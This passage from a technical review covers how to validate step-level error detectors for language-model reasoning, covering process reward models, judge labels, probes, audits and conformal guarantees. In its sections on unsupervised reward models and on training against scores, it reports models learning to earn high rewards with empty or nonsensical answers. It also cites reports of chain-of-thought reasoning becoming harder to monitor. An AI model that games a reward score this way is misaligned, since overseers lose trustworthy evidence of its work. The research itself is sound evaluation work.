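Label errors also limit how high a PR-AUC can go. Suppose that people and the judge each mark 15% of steps as wrong but disagree on 13% of all steps, and that half of the disagreements are false alarms by the judge and half are misses. A score that matched people's verdicts perfectly would then have a PR-AUC of about 0.43 against the judge's labels. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the limit would be about 0.31, and if all were misses, about 0.54. The best method on ProofNet has a PR-AUC of 0.329, so label errors may explain the low scores there as much as the methods do. The same calculation for MATH, using the 4.7% disagreement on PRM800K, gives a limit of about 0.79.

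The judge's instructions also make the target ambiguous. The judge must check whether each step is correct and relevant, and report errors that "would prevent the student from reaching the correct solution". In the pencils trace, a judge could mark the valid conversion to dozens as redundant. It could also pass both arithmetic mistakes because they cancel out. Seeing the reference answer helps a judge notice errors, but also makes it easier to confuse whether a step is valid with whether the trace reaches the correct answer.

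When DeepSeek-R1 labels both the training steps and the test steps, a head could score well by learning the judge's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. The self-labelled head helps check for this because its training labels came from a different model. It averaged 0.559 over the eight datasets, against 0.551 for the DeepSeek-labelled head, so using the same judge for training and testing seems to have given little advantage.

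The comparison is still partly circular because both judges followed the same instructions and saw the reference answers, whereas the process reward models learned from labels that defined errors differently. The heads may lead on planning partly because they learned the definition used in the test. Ni and colleagues could remove the judge's mistakes by scoring every method on the roughly 1,000 steps that people labelled outside PRM800K, but the shared definition would remain because the annotators followed the same instructions as the judge.

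### Internal signals in longer traces

The traces in this comparison were short. Ni and colleagues' prompt turned off Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning, and an average MATH solution had about six steps and 200 tokens. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results for Qwen3 models using extended reasoning on hard mathematics problems, with steps of at least 400 tokens.

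They estimated the success probability at many points in each wrong trace by sampling up to 16 continuations. In some traces, the model could still have recovered at every point they tested. In others, the success probability never rose above 0.1 again after a certain step. They aimed to locate that step from hidden states.

At 4 billion parameters, a classifier trained to predict the step did not beat a rule based only on trace length in any of ten runs. An average of five such classifiers beat the rule under one of two training settings. At 8 billion parameters, the only kind of classifier tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

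A hidden-state classifier trained on final answers did somewhat better at its own task, predicting whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 at both model sizes, but a classifier using only text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. For the larger model, the hidden-state classifier also assigned a success probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the traces that had become unrecoverable partway through.

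This does not contradict the uncertainty-head results, because validity and success probability are different targets. Subhnil and colleagues' target also depends on later parts of the trace, which are not available to a classifier given only the prefix. But their length rule is a good test of whether a score contains information beyond position, and Ni and colleagues' step comparison does not include a similar test.

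### Unsupervised process reward models

Gadetsky and colleagues do without reference answers too. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives each sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities after step $t$, scaled to add up to 1, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+ + \log p_j^-.$$

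For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps.

Suppose the model gives the four pencil steps plus signs with probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, each time after reading plus signs on the earlier steps. Taking the exponential of each score gives a probability for each candidate:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 0.1 | 0.10 |
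| Product | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Subtraction | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Addition | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.09 |

The paper's baseline judge chooses the most probable candidate for each solution separately. The new method instead puts about 13 solutions into one text, each with a guess at its first error, and averages their scores. The signs on earlier solutions act as examples for the later ones, so a set of guesses scores well when the model rates the signs as plausible together.

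This has a loophole. If every guess is "no error", the model picks up the pattern and predicts another plus sign whatever the next step contains. The same happens if every guess is the first step. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty once these two kinds of guess make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

They then train a process reward model, built from the same language model, to propose good guesses. If $p_\theta(j \mid \tau_n)$ is its distribution over the first error in solution $\tau_n$, training maximises the expected value of

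$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_n)\big).$$

The entropy term $H$ keeps the model from settling on one answer too soon. With $\gamma = 1$, the model became almost certain of its guesses by the 400th training step, and with $\gamma = 9$, its distribution stayed close to uniform, so training used $\gamma = 3$. After training, the model scores each solution on its own.

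On ProcessBench, F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K, from 42.8 to 52.6 on MATH, from 29.4 to 42.7 on OlympiadBench and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The new average of 48.4 is still below the 56.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the unsupervised model located only 34% of the first errors.

Gadetsky and colleagues argue that choosing among solutions does not require locating errors precisely. Their model averaged 60.1% accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions, while the supervised models ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. These scores are so close that they barely distinguish a good error detector from a poor one.

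When the scores were used as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a process reward model trained on human labels failed within 50 iterations because the model being trained learned to get high rewards for empty or nonsensical answers. The unsupervised version lasted the whole run, but it eventually failed with a general 7-billion-parameter model, which wrote one sensible step and stopped.

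The objective doesn't depend on whether a step is true, so this method, like claim-by-claim checking, can't catch a false claim in which the underlying model has high confidence.

### ProcessBench and later benchmarks

PRM800K is widely used for training, but its labels stop at the first error, so they contain little information about how a trace recovers. To address this, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, predict the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. These are like the error and recovery probabilities in the previous section's hidden Markov model, except that they depend on the text. Gan and colleagues train their model on a fifth of PRM800K together with labels for final answers. The final-answer labels supply most of the evidence about repairs.

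The solutions in ProcessBench come from 12 models and average about seven steps. It is hard to score well on the benchmark by guessing from a step's position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that such guesses can locate 19 to 23% of the errors on three of ProcessBench's subsets. Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, located 52% on GSM8K, 38% on MATH and 33% on Omni-MATH.

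*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark outside mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution, then discussed disagreements in up to two rounds. They reached full agreement on 72 to 92% of the retained solutions, depending on the field. The project discarded about 15% of the original solutions, mostly because the annotators reached no majority or the label conflicted with the final answer. The table gives average F1 on both benchmarks. "Reasoning" means the judge model reasoned at length before its verdict.

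| Scorer | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash, reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |

The process reward models trained on mathematics lose half or more of their F1 on other subjects. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other fields, is the weakest on ProcessBench but beats both of the 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics on LSR-Ben. Good results on mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a model's step scores can be trusted in law or medicine.

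The scorers also fail in different ways. In solutions with errors, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time on average and flagged an earlier, correct step 23% of the time. The four best judge models, without long reasoning, averaged 27% for missed errors and 29% for flagging too early. GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early in 42% of these solutions.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-mini, an older model, at 87.9 on ProcessBench, the highest score in recent comparisons. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter process reward model, which reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts as well as the current step, scores 75.8. The gap between o1-mini and Gemini-3.8-flash may come from different prompts. Neither comparison includes the strongest models now available, so the best achievable score is probably higher.

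The same process reward model scores 74.6 on PRMBench, the highest in the comparison. Models planted errors of chosen types in that benchmark, and people checked them. On Agent Error Bench, which covers household tasks, online shopping and general assistance, the model located the earliest error in 54% of failed agent runs, compared with 45% for the best method built on GPT-4.1.

### Measuring the scorer's own uncertainty

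A judge model's verdict on a step can be uncertain too. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, measure this with what they call CoT Entropy (CoT stands for chain of thought). The judge writes ten critiques of the same step, each ending in a "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the step contains an error. If $p_i(e)$ is the probability of verdict $e$ after critique $i$, and there are $m$ critiques, the score is

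$$-\sum_{e}\bar p(e)\log \bar p(e), \qquad \bar p(e) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(e).$$

Suppose five critiques lead to error probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, which has an entropy of 0.67. If all five critiques had led to 0.4, the entropy would be the same even though they agreed. Ye and colleagues separate the two cases by subtracting the average entropy of the five individual verdicts. The remainder is 0.31 in the first case, where the verdict depends on the critique, and 0 in the second. In their tests, the remainder predicted the judge's mistakes almost as well as the full entropy did.

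CoT Entropy indicates whether the judge's verdict is reliable, not whether the step is wrong. A step can have low CoT Entropy because the judge is sure it is wrong.

Ye and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2-Math-72B as the judge on 1,152 PRM800K steps, of which 129 (11.2%) were wrong. The method predicted whether the judge's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the similarity of the critiques' embeddings and 0.41 for an entropy that did not group the critiques by verdict.

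The much simpler rule of distrusting every verdict of "error" would have a higher AUROC, about 0.87, since the judge's accuracy of 77.4% and F1 of 0.40 imply roughly 220 false alarms and 40 missed errors. But this rule would also discard every error the judge had found. The practical benefit of CoT Entropy is easier to see in the F1 on the verdicts that remain after the least certain ones are set aside. Averaged over keeping between 30% and 100% of the verdicts, this F1 was about 0.50 with CoT Entropy, against 0.40 when verdicts were set aside at random.

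Newer process reward models estimate their own reliability without extra samples. BetaPRM, the method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), predicts both a probability $\mu$ that the step is correct and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the model considers that probability reliable. The step's score is

$$\mu - 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A step with $\mu = 0.8$ scores 0.75 if $\kappa$ is 15 and 0.70 if $\kappa$ is 3. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares BetaPRM with its own method, BayesianPRM, on VisualProcessBench, which has 26,950 human step labels for problems with images. F1 was 59.8 for a standard process reward model, 60.8 for BetaPRM and 62.2 for BayesianPRM.

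## How to validate a proxy where no verifier exists

The comparisons in earlier sections relied on large sets of labels, which are missing where a proxy would be most useful. A law firm that wants to flag doubtful steps in a model's case analyses can pay experts to check a few hundred steps, but not tens of thousands. It can do much of the testing on tasks with a verifier, or by changing the text and checking how the score changes, and use the experts for questions those tests can't answer.

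### Naming the target

A team should write down what counts as a wrong step before it computes any scores, because a score can pass under one definition and fail under another, as model certainty did in the pencils trace. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats the correctness of single steps as ill-defined after the first error and labels prefixes instead, so every step in the pencils trace from the product onwards counts as wrong. That definition suits a program that sends the model back to the first error, but someone who quotes single claims from a trace needs labels that record whether each claim is true.

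Smaller choices, such as how to count neutral steps, also matter. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) counts the neutral steps in PRM800K as unsound, which makes 8.7% of the steps unsound. In the PRM800K sample used in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026), only 4.2% of steps are wrong. The neutral steps probably explain much of this difference, and the higher rate doubles the chance level of PR-AUC.

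Two experts can test the definition by independently labeling the same 50 or so steps. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work.

### Base rate, length and position

A useful score has to beat rules that ignore the reasoning. Labeling every step as sound is 91.6% accurate on Murugaboopathy and colleagues' test steps but finds no errors. The F1 of Step Aware Reasoning Energy was barely higher than that of a rule that ignores the reasoning.

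Length and position are harder to rule out. Cheung and colleagues trained one logistic regression only on surface features, such as a step's length, its number in the trace and its punctuation. They trained another on those features plus internal signals from Llama-3.1-8B, including likelihood, entropy, energy-style scores and summaries of hidden states. These are the AUROCs of both regressions for finding wrong steps, next to those of the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

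| Dataset | Surface features | With internal signals | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ProcessBench | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| PRMBench | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| PRM800K | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Adding the internal signals to length, position and punctuation gave no improvement on ProcessBench. The gain was 0.04 on Arithmetic and GSM8K, and some of that may come from extra text features in the larger set. The jump on Math-Shepherd looks suspicious, because the process reward model ranks the same labels slightly worse than chance. One of the added features may reflect how the labels were made.

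The surface features probably do so well on PRM800K because its labels stop at the first incorrect step. This means a wrong step is usually the last one in its trace, and the features include both the step's number and the total number of steps, which together identify the last step.

A bias shared by the score and the labels can also make an uninformative score look good. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about response length and shows that such a bias shifts AUROC systematically, so a larger test set does not remove the shift.

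Suppose 100 steps are long, 100 are short, and all 200 are correct. A judge model biased against long steps marks 20 of the long ones and 5 of the short ones as wrong. A score that measures only length then has an AUROC of 0.67 against the judge's labels, even though none of the steps is wrong.

Judges do have biases like this. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human labels on PRM800K, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that its strictness increased towards the end of a trace. It also rated calculations as sound less often than the human labels did, by 14.6 percentage points. A score that merely rises with step number would look better than it is if it were tested against the judge's labels.

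The remedy is to compare wrong steps with right ones of similar length and position, preferably from the same trace, which also controls for question difficulty. *InfoDensity* (2026) also excludes all steps after the first error, so that earlier mistakes do not affect the scores it compares. When it analyses whole traces, it leaves out the final step, whose tokens mostly reflect the answer's format.

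Zhao's study of answer entropy shows why such controls are necessary. In that study, 81% of traces with at most three steps had no rise in entropy, compared with 65% of those with six or more. To control for difficulty, Zhao grouped the problems by how many of three sampled answers agreed. The accuracy gap between traces with and without a rise was 18 to 24 points in every group, so difficulty, at least as measured by agreement, does not explain the gap.

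If a score loses its advantage among steps of similar length and position, a word count could replace it. Otherwise, the score contains some information about the reasoning.

### Changing the cut, the wording and the meaning

A new step boundary alone can change a verdict, as in the six-token example, so a validation study should repeat its main comparison with a second rule for dividing traces into steps. Zhao's segmentation check only removed traces with fewer than three steps and left the others divided as before, so its unchanged result is little evidence that the finding would hold under a different rule.

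Rewording a step without changing its claim tests whether a score responds to style, and the score should stay nearly the same. After a small edit that makes the claim false, the score should indicate more doubt. For example, "17 × 24 = 408" could be reworded as "17 times 24 equals 408" and made false as "17 × 24 = 418". Both tests are needed because the size of one change in the score is meaningful only when compared with the other.

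| Version of the step | Mean surprisal | Semantic entropy of the next step | Judge's probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 408 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 24 times 17 comes to 408 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 17 × 24 = 418 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The judge passes, but mean surprisal fails because rewording the step changes it more than introducing the error does. Semantic entropy also fails because it depends only on the text before the step, so neither change can affect it.

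Editing a step can easily change more than intended. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for such edits in a study plan that has no results yet. An edit should change exactly one claim and at most 20% of the step's tokens. It should keep the same units and entities, add no new premise and give no hint of the expected answer. A program then checks the edit where possible. Otherwise, two validators that did not produce the edit must both accept it.

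These rules will reject many edits. For planning, Shukla and colleagues assume that 55% of candidate edits pass. At that rate, three attempts per trace would produce fewer than two usable edits 42.5% of the time, and five attempts would do so 13.1% of the time.

Passing this test shows that a score responds to meaning, but not that it finds the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect. A model often assigns low probability to a planted error but high probability to the errors it makes itself. The edited steps should therefore supplement a set of natural errors.

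### From checkable tasks to a new domain

Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty method should pass tests in mathematics or programming, where a program can check correctness, before anyone applies it to open-ended text. Failing these tests is strong evidence against a method, but passing them is weaker evidence for it, because the threshold and even the ranking may not transfer to open-ended text.

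In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) measured how well score thresholds transfer between benchmarks for seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The scores included a summary of token probabilities and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Balaji set the thresholds on GSM8K so that the error rate among accepted traces should not exceed the model's overall error rate there. Balaji then applied the same thresholds to tests of science, common sense and logic, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score.

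In 45 combinations, the error rate among all traces on the new task was above the target, and the error rate among accepted traces was also above it in 40 of them. In the other 27, the error rate among all traces was below the target, and the accepted traces always met it. The error rate among accepted traces was typically 94% of the rate among all traces, so using the thresholds was hardly better than accepting every trace.

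Rankings can transfer better than thresholds. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* also chose traces on graduate-level science questions and two sections of the law school admission test, using two models. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps in entropy beat average accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and question set, while choosing by self-certainty beat it in three. Both this study and Balaji's judged whole traces by their final answers, so transfer may differ for single steps.

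Before using a threshold in a domain without a verifier, such as law, one can set it on mathematics and test it on code and logic puzzles, where answers can be checked. If the error rate changes a lot between these domains, there is no reason to expect it to hold in law. Even if it stays stable, law may still differ, and only expert labels on legal reasoning can show whether it does.

### What the flags are worth

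Suppose a detector examines 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 70% of the wrong steps (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the right steps unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 35 | 15 |
| Right steps | 190 | 760 |

The detector flags 225 steps, and 35 of them (16%) contain errors. This can still be useful, because a person who checks every flagged step reads less than a quarter of the steps and finds 70% of the errors. The flags would be a poor basis for rejecting steps automatically, since that would also discard 190 correct steps.

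The same detector's flags would be right 60% of the time if 300 steps were wrong instead of 50. Precision measured on a benchmark full of errors therefore does not apply to ordinary use, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Chen and colleagues recommend fixing the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and reporting how many errors a method still finds. In this example, a detector that found only 20% of the errors at that level would raise about 11 flags, and 10 of them would be right. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct steps, even if the detector flags none of them.

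### Auditing flagged and unflagged steps

If experts check only the flagged steps, they can measure precision but can't tell how many errors the detector missed. They also need to check a random sample of unflagged steps.

Suppose the experts check 100 unflagged steps and find no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate they would find no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048). Dividing 3 by the number of steps checked gives roughly this upper limit. At 3%, the 775 unflagged steps would contain about 23 errors, and the detector would have found only 35 of 58, or 60%. To lower the limit to 1%, the experts would have to check about 300 steps without finding an error.

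In the table above, 15 of the 775 unflagged steps are wrong. A random audit of 100 unflagged steps would miss all 15 about 12% of the time.

Flagged steps are more likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to check a larger share of them and weight the results to correct for this. Suppose experts check 50 of the 225 flagged steps and find 8 errors, then check 100 of the 775 unflagged steps and find 2. Each flagged step in the audit represents 4.5 steps and each unflagged one 7.75, so the estimates are 36 flagged errors and 15.5 missed ones. The estimated sensitivity is 36/51.5, or 70%. Without the weights it would be 8/10, or 80%, which is too high. The weighted estimate is still rough because the audit found only two missed errors.

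The experts should not know which steps the detector flagged. Shukla and colleagues also plan to hide the final answer until the annotators have judged the reasoning, so that a correct answer does not make a bad step look sound.

Steps from the same problem tend to share errors, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated steps. In Murugaboopathy and colleagues' regressions, accounting for this made the standard errors 3 to 3.5 times larger. An audit can mostly avoid this by sampling at most one step from each problem.

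A small expert audit can also correct the estimate from a cheap rater that labels every step. The simplest method takes the rater's average over all steps and adds the average of the expert's score minus the rater's score on the audited steps. GPT-5-mini rated 83.1% of the PRM800K steps as correct. If an audit showed that this rate was 8.2 percentage points too low, the corrected estimate would be 91.3%.

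Murugaboopathy and colleagues use a more elaborate version to estimate how soundness depends on features such as a step's type and position. With 200 expert labels, this version had about a seventh of the error of using the expert labels alone. The advantage disappeared above roughly 1,000 labels.

When GPT-5-mini graded new steps with a description of the rater's bias in its prompt, the gap between its average and the experts' fell from 7.8 to 0.9 points, and its F1 on unsound steps rose by 32%. But the description changed only how strict the rater was. It was no better at separating sound steps from unsound ones when both classes counted equally, so a corrected average is not evidence of better detection.

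### What conformal guarantees need

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn a score into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Cheung and colleagues apply it to prefixes. Their method, CROP, keeps the steps of a trace up to the first one whose doubt score exceeds a threshold. It counts a failure if any of the kept steps is wrong. With $n$ labelled traces and a target risk $\alpha$, it chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

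$$\frac{1 + \text{number of failures}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 traces and a target of 5%, the threshold can allow up to nine failures, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.05. The probability that the kept part of a new trace contains an error is then at most 5%. With fewer than 19 traces, no threshold qualifies.

This requires the new traces to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, both sets should come from the same model, prompt and mix of tasks, and the same labelling rules should apply to both. The score must also be fixed before calibration. Steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way, because the method counts whole traces.

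The guarantee holds even when the score is poor. Random scores met the 5% target but kept only 27% of the steps on GSM8K, compared with 82% for the process reward model. The share of steps kept is therefore the better measure of a score, and it does not always rise with AUROC. Combining the process reward model with the other features raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.87 to 0.88 but lowered the share kept to 63%, because a single early false alarm ends the prefix.

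The 5% is an average over all traces, most of which contained no errors. Among traces with errors, the kept part included an error 30 to 38% of the time, depending on where the first error was. The risk was also higher, at 9.7%, for traces with ten or more steps. When Cheung and colleagues trained and calibrated the method on Arithmetic and used it on GSM8K, which breaks the exchangeability requirement, the risk rose to 14.8%.

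The guarantee is also relative to the labels, so if the labellers share a misconception, the method will certify steps that contain it. Related methods for sets of claims need even more information. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) discusses one that preserves the logical order of claims, and points out that it requires the true dependencies between them, which may not be available.

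Conformal methods can also determine when not to answer. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, 2026) combined several traces per problem in a score-weighted vote, which was 87.4% accurate on GSM8K. Abstaining on fewer than 5% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%. The gain depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the conformal guarantee does not ensure good separation.

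Small calibration sets often can't support any guarantee. Balaji studied certificates that the error rate among accepted traces is below a target, with 90% confidence. For a target of 10% and a choice of 20 possible thresholds, the accepted part of the calibration set must contain at least

$$\frac{\log(20/0.1)}{-\log(1-0.1)} \approx 50.3,$$

or 51 traces, all without errors. If some accepted traces are wrong, the minimum is higher.

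A procedure that rarely issues certificates can meet a guaranteed limit on its overall failure rate even if most of those certificates are wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of attempts, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The overall failure rate was therefore about 0.3%, far below the guaranteed limit of 10%. A report of such a guarantee should include how often the procedure issues a certificate.

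### Whether the written step affects the answer

A proxy can score a written step correctly without showing whether the model used that step to reach its answer. One way to test this is to change the step, let the model continue and check whether the answer changes. In the pencils problem, changing 408 to 418 should change the answer from 375 to 385. Shukla and colleagues would record that prediction before running the model, then measure how often the answer changes as predicted. If the answer stays at 375, the model may have corrected the error without mentioning it, or it may not have used the step.

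Cheung and colleagues, in a related experiment, removed steps instead of changing them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B problems that a model from the same family had answered incorrectly and measured how often it repeated the wrong answer.

| What Llama-3.1-8B received | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| Question and the prefix kept by CROP | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Question and full trace | 74.3% | 31.1% |

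The written steps clearly influenced the new answer, but a full trace also contains the wrong answer, which the model could copy. In one case, CROP removed a false sum, 3 × 47 + 12 = 147, and kept 14 correct steps. Given those steps, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the same false sum again, so it did not need to see the error to reproduce it. It got the right answer, 153, when given only the question.

These tests show how a model uses text it is given, so they are only indirect evidence about the computation that produced the original trace. The gap between the two may be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that this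 ability closely follows improvements in pretraining.

Scores based on continuations can also miss a false step if the model can solve the problem without its written steps. The model may still reach the right answer, so the success probability would stay high and the answer entropy low. A proxy based on the text of the step could still detect the error, which matters if people will rely on the explanation.

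### Selecting or training on the score

Choosing the trace with the best score also favours errors that the score can't detect. Suppose 1% of a model's traces are wrong but score higher than any correct trace. Choosing the best-scoring of 32 independent samples would then return one of these wrong traces 27.5% of the time (1 − 0.99³²), compared with 1% for a single sample.

Balaji tested this with two 4-billion-parameter models by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 traces per problem. The thresholds came from ordinary traces. The table shows the error rate among accepted traces divided by the target, so a value above 1 means the error rate exceeded the target.

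| Model and score | One trace | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe on hidden states | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In three of the four cases, selection pushed the error rate above the target. These error rates are imprecise because the procedure accepted any traces in only 3 to 14% of its runs. Adding more candidates can also lower accuracy. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the chosen trace peaked at two candidates and then fell by 3.3 percentage points, while with the probe on Qwen3.5-4B it kept rising, by 7.7 points.

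Setting the threshold on traces selected in the same way restores the guarantee, but with 32 candidates this left almost no accepted traces in three of the four cases.

Training can go further because it changes which traces a model can write. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded falling entropy without checking answers, accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 43.3% to 23.3%. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, a model learned within 50 iterations to get high rewards from a process reward model by giving empty or nonsensical answers. These experiments show that a score can fail as a reward, but neither group measured how the score's ranking of wrong steps changed during training.

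To check whether a score stays valid as a model trains against it, researchers would need expert labels on traces from several points in training and would have to compute the score's AUROC at each point. If AUROC falls while the average score improves, the model is learning to raise the score rather than to reason better. Shukla and colleagues recommend regular audits with new kinds of edits and independent human labels, since a model could adapt to familiar tests.

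### New and larger models

A score needs new tests after a change of model, because the change can alter its scale, ranking and even direction, as instruction tuning did for answer entropy in tests by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues. Several other changes also require new tests.

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Direction of the score, baselines, threshold and expert audit |
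| Prompt or sampling temperature | Threshold and a small audit |
| Rule for dividing traces | Baselines and threshold |
| Subject matter | Threshold and expert audit |
| Use of the score for selection or training | Audit of the selected or newly trained traces |

Results on small models do not reliably predict results on larger ones. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* compared three sizes of Qwen3 on the 30 AIME 2025 problems.

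| How the trace was chosen | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Highest self-certainty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Fewest jumps in entropy | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Self-certainty helped the two smaller models and hurt the largest. With so few problems, the reversal could be partly due to chance, but it happened within a single model family and a narrow range of sizes. The strongest current models differ from these three much more than the three differ from each other.

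Better models also make fewer mistakes, which lowers a detector's precision even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, the detector with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 7 of them and raises 198 false alarms. About 3% of its flags are right, compared with 16% when 50 steps were wrong.
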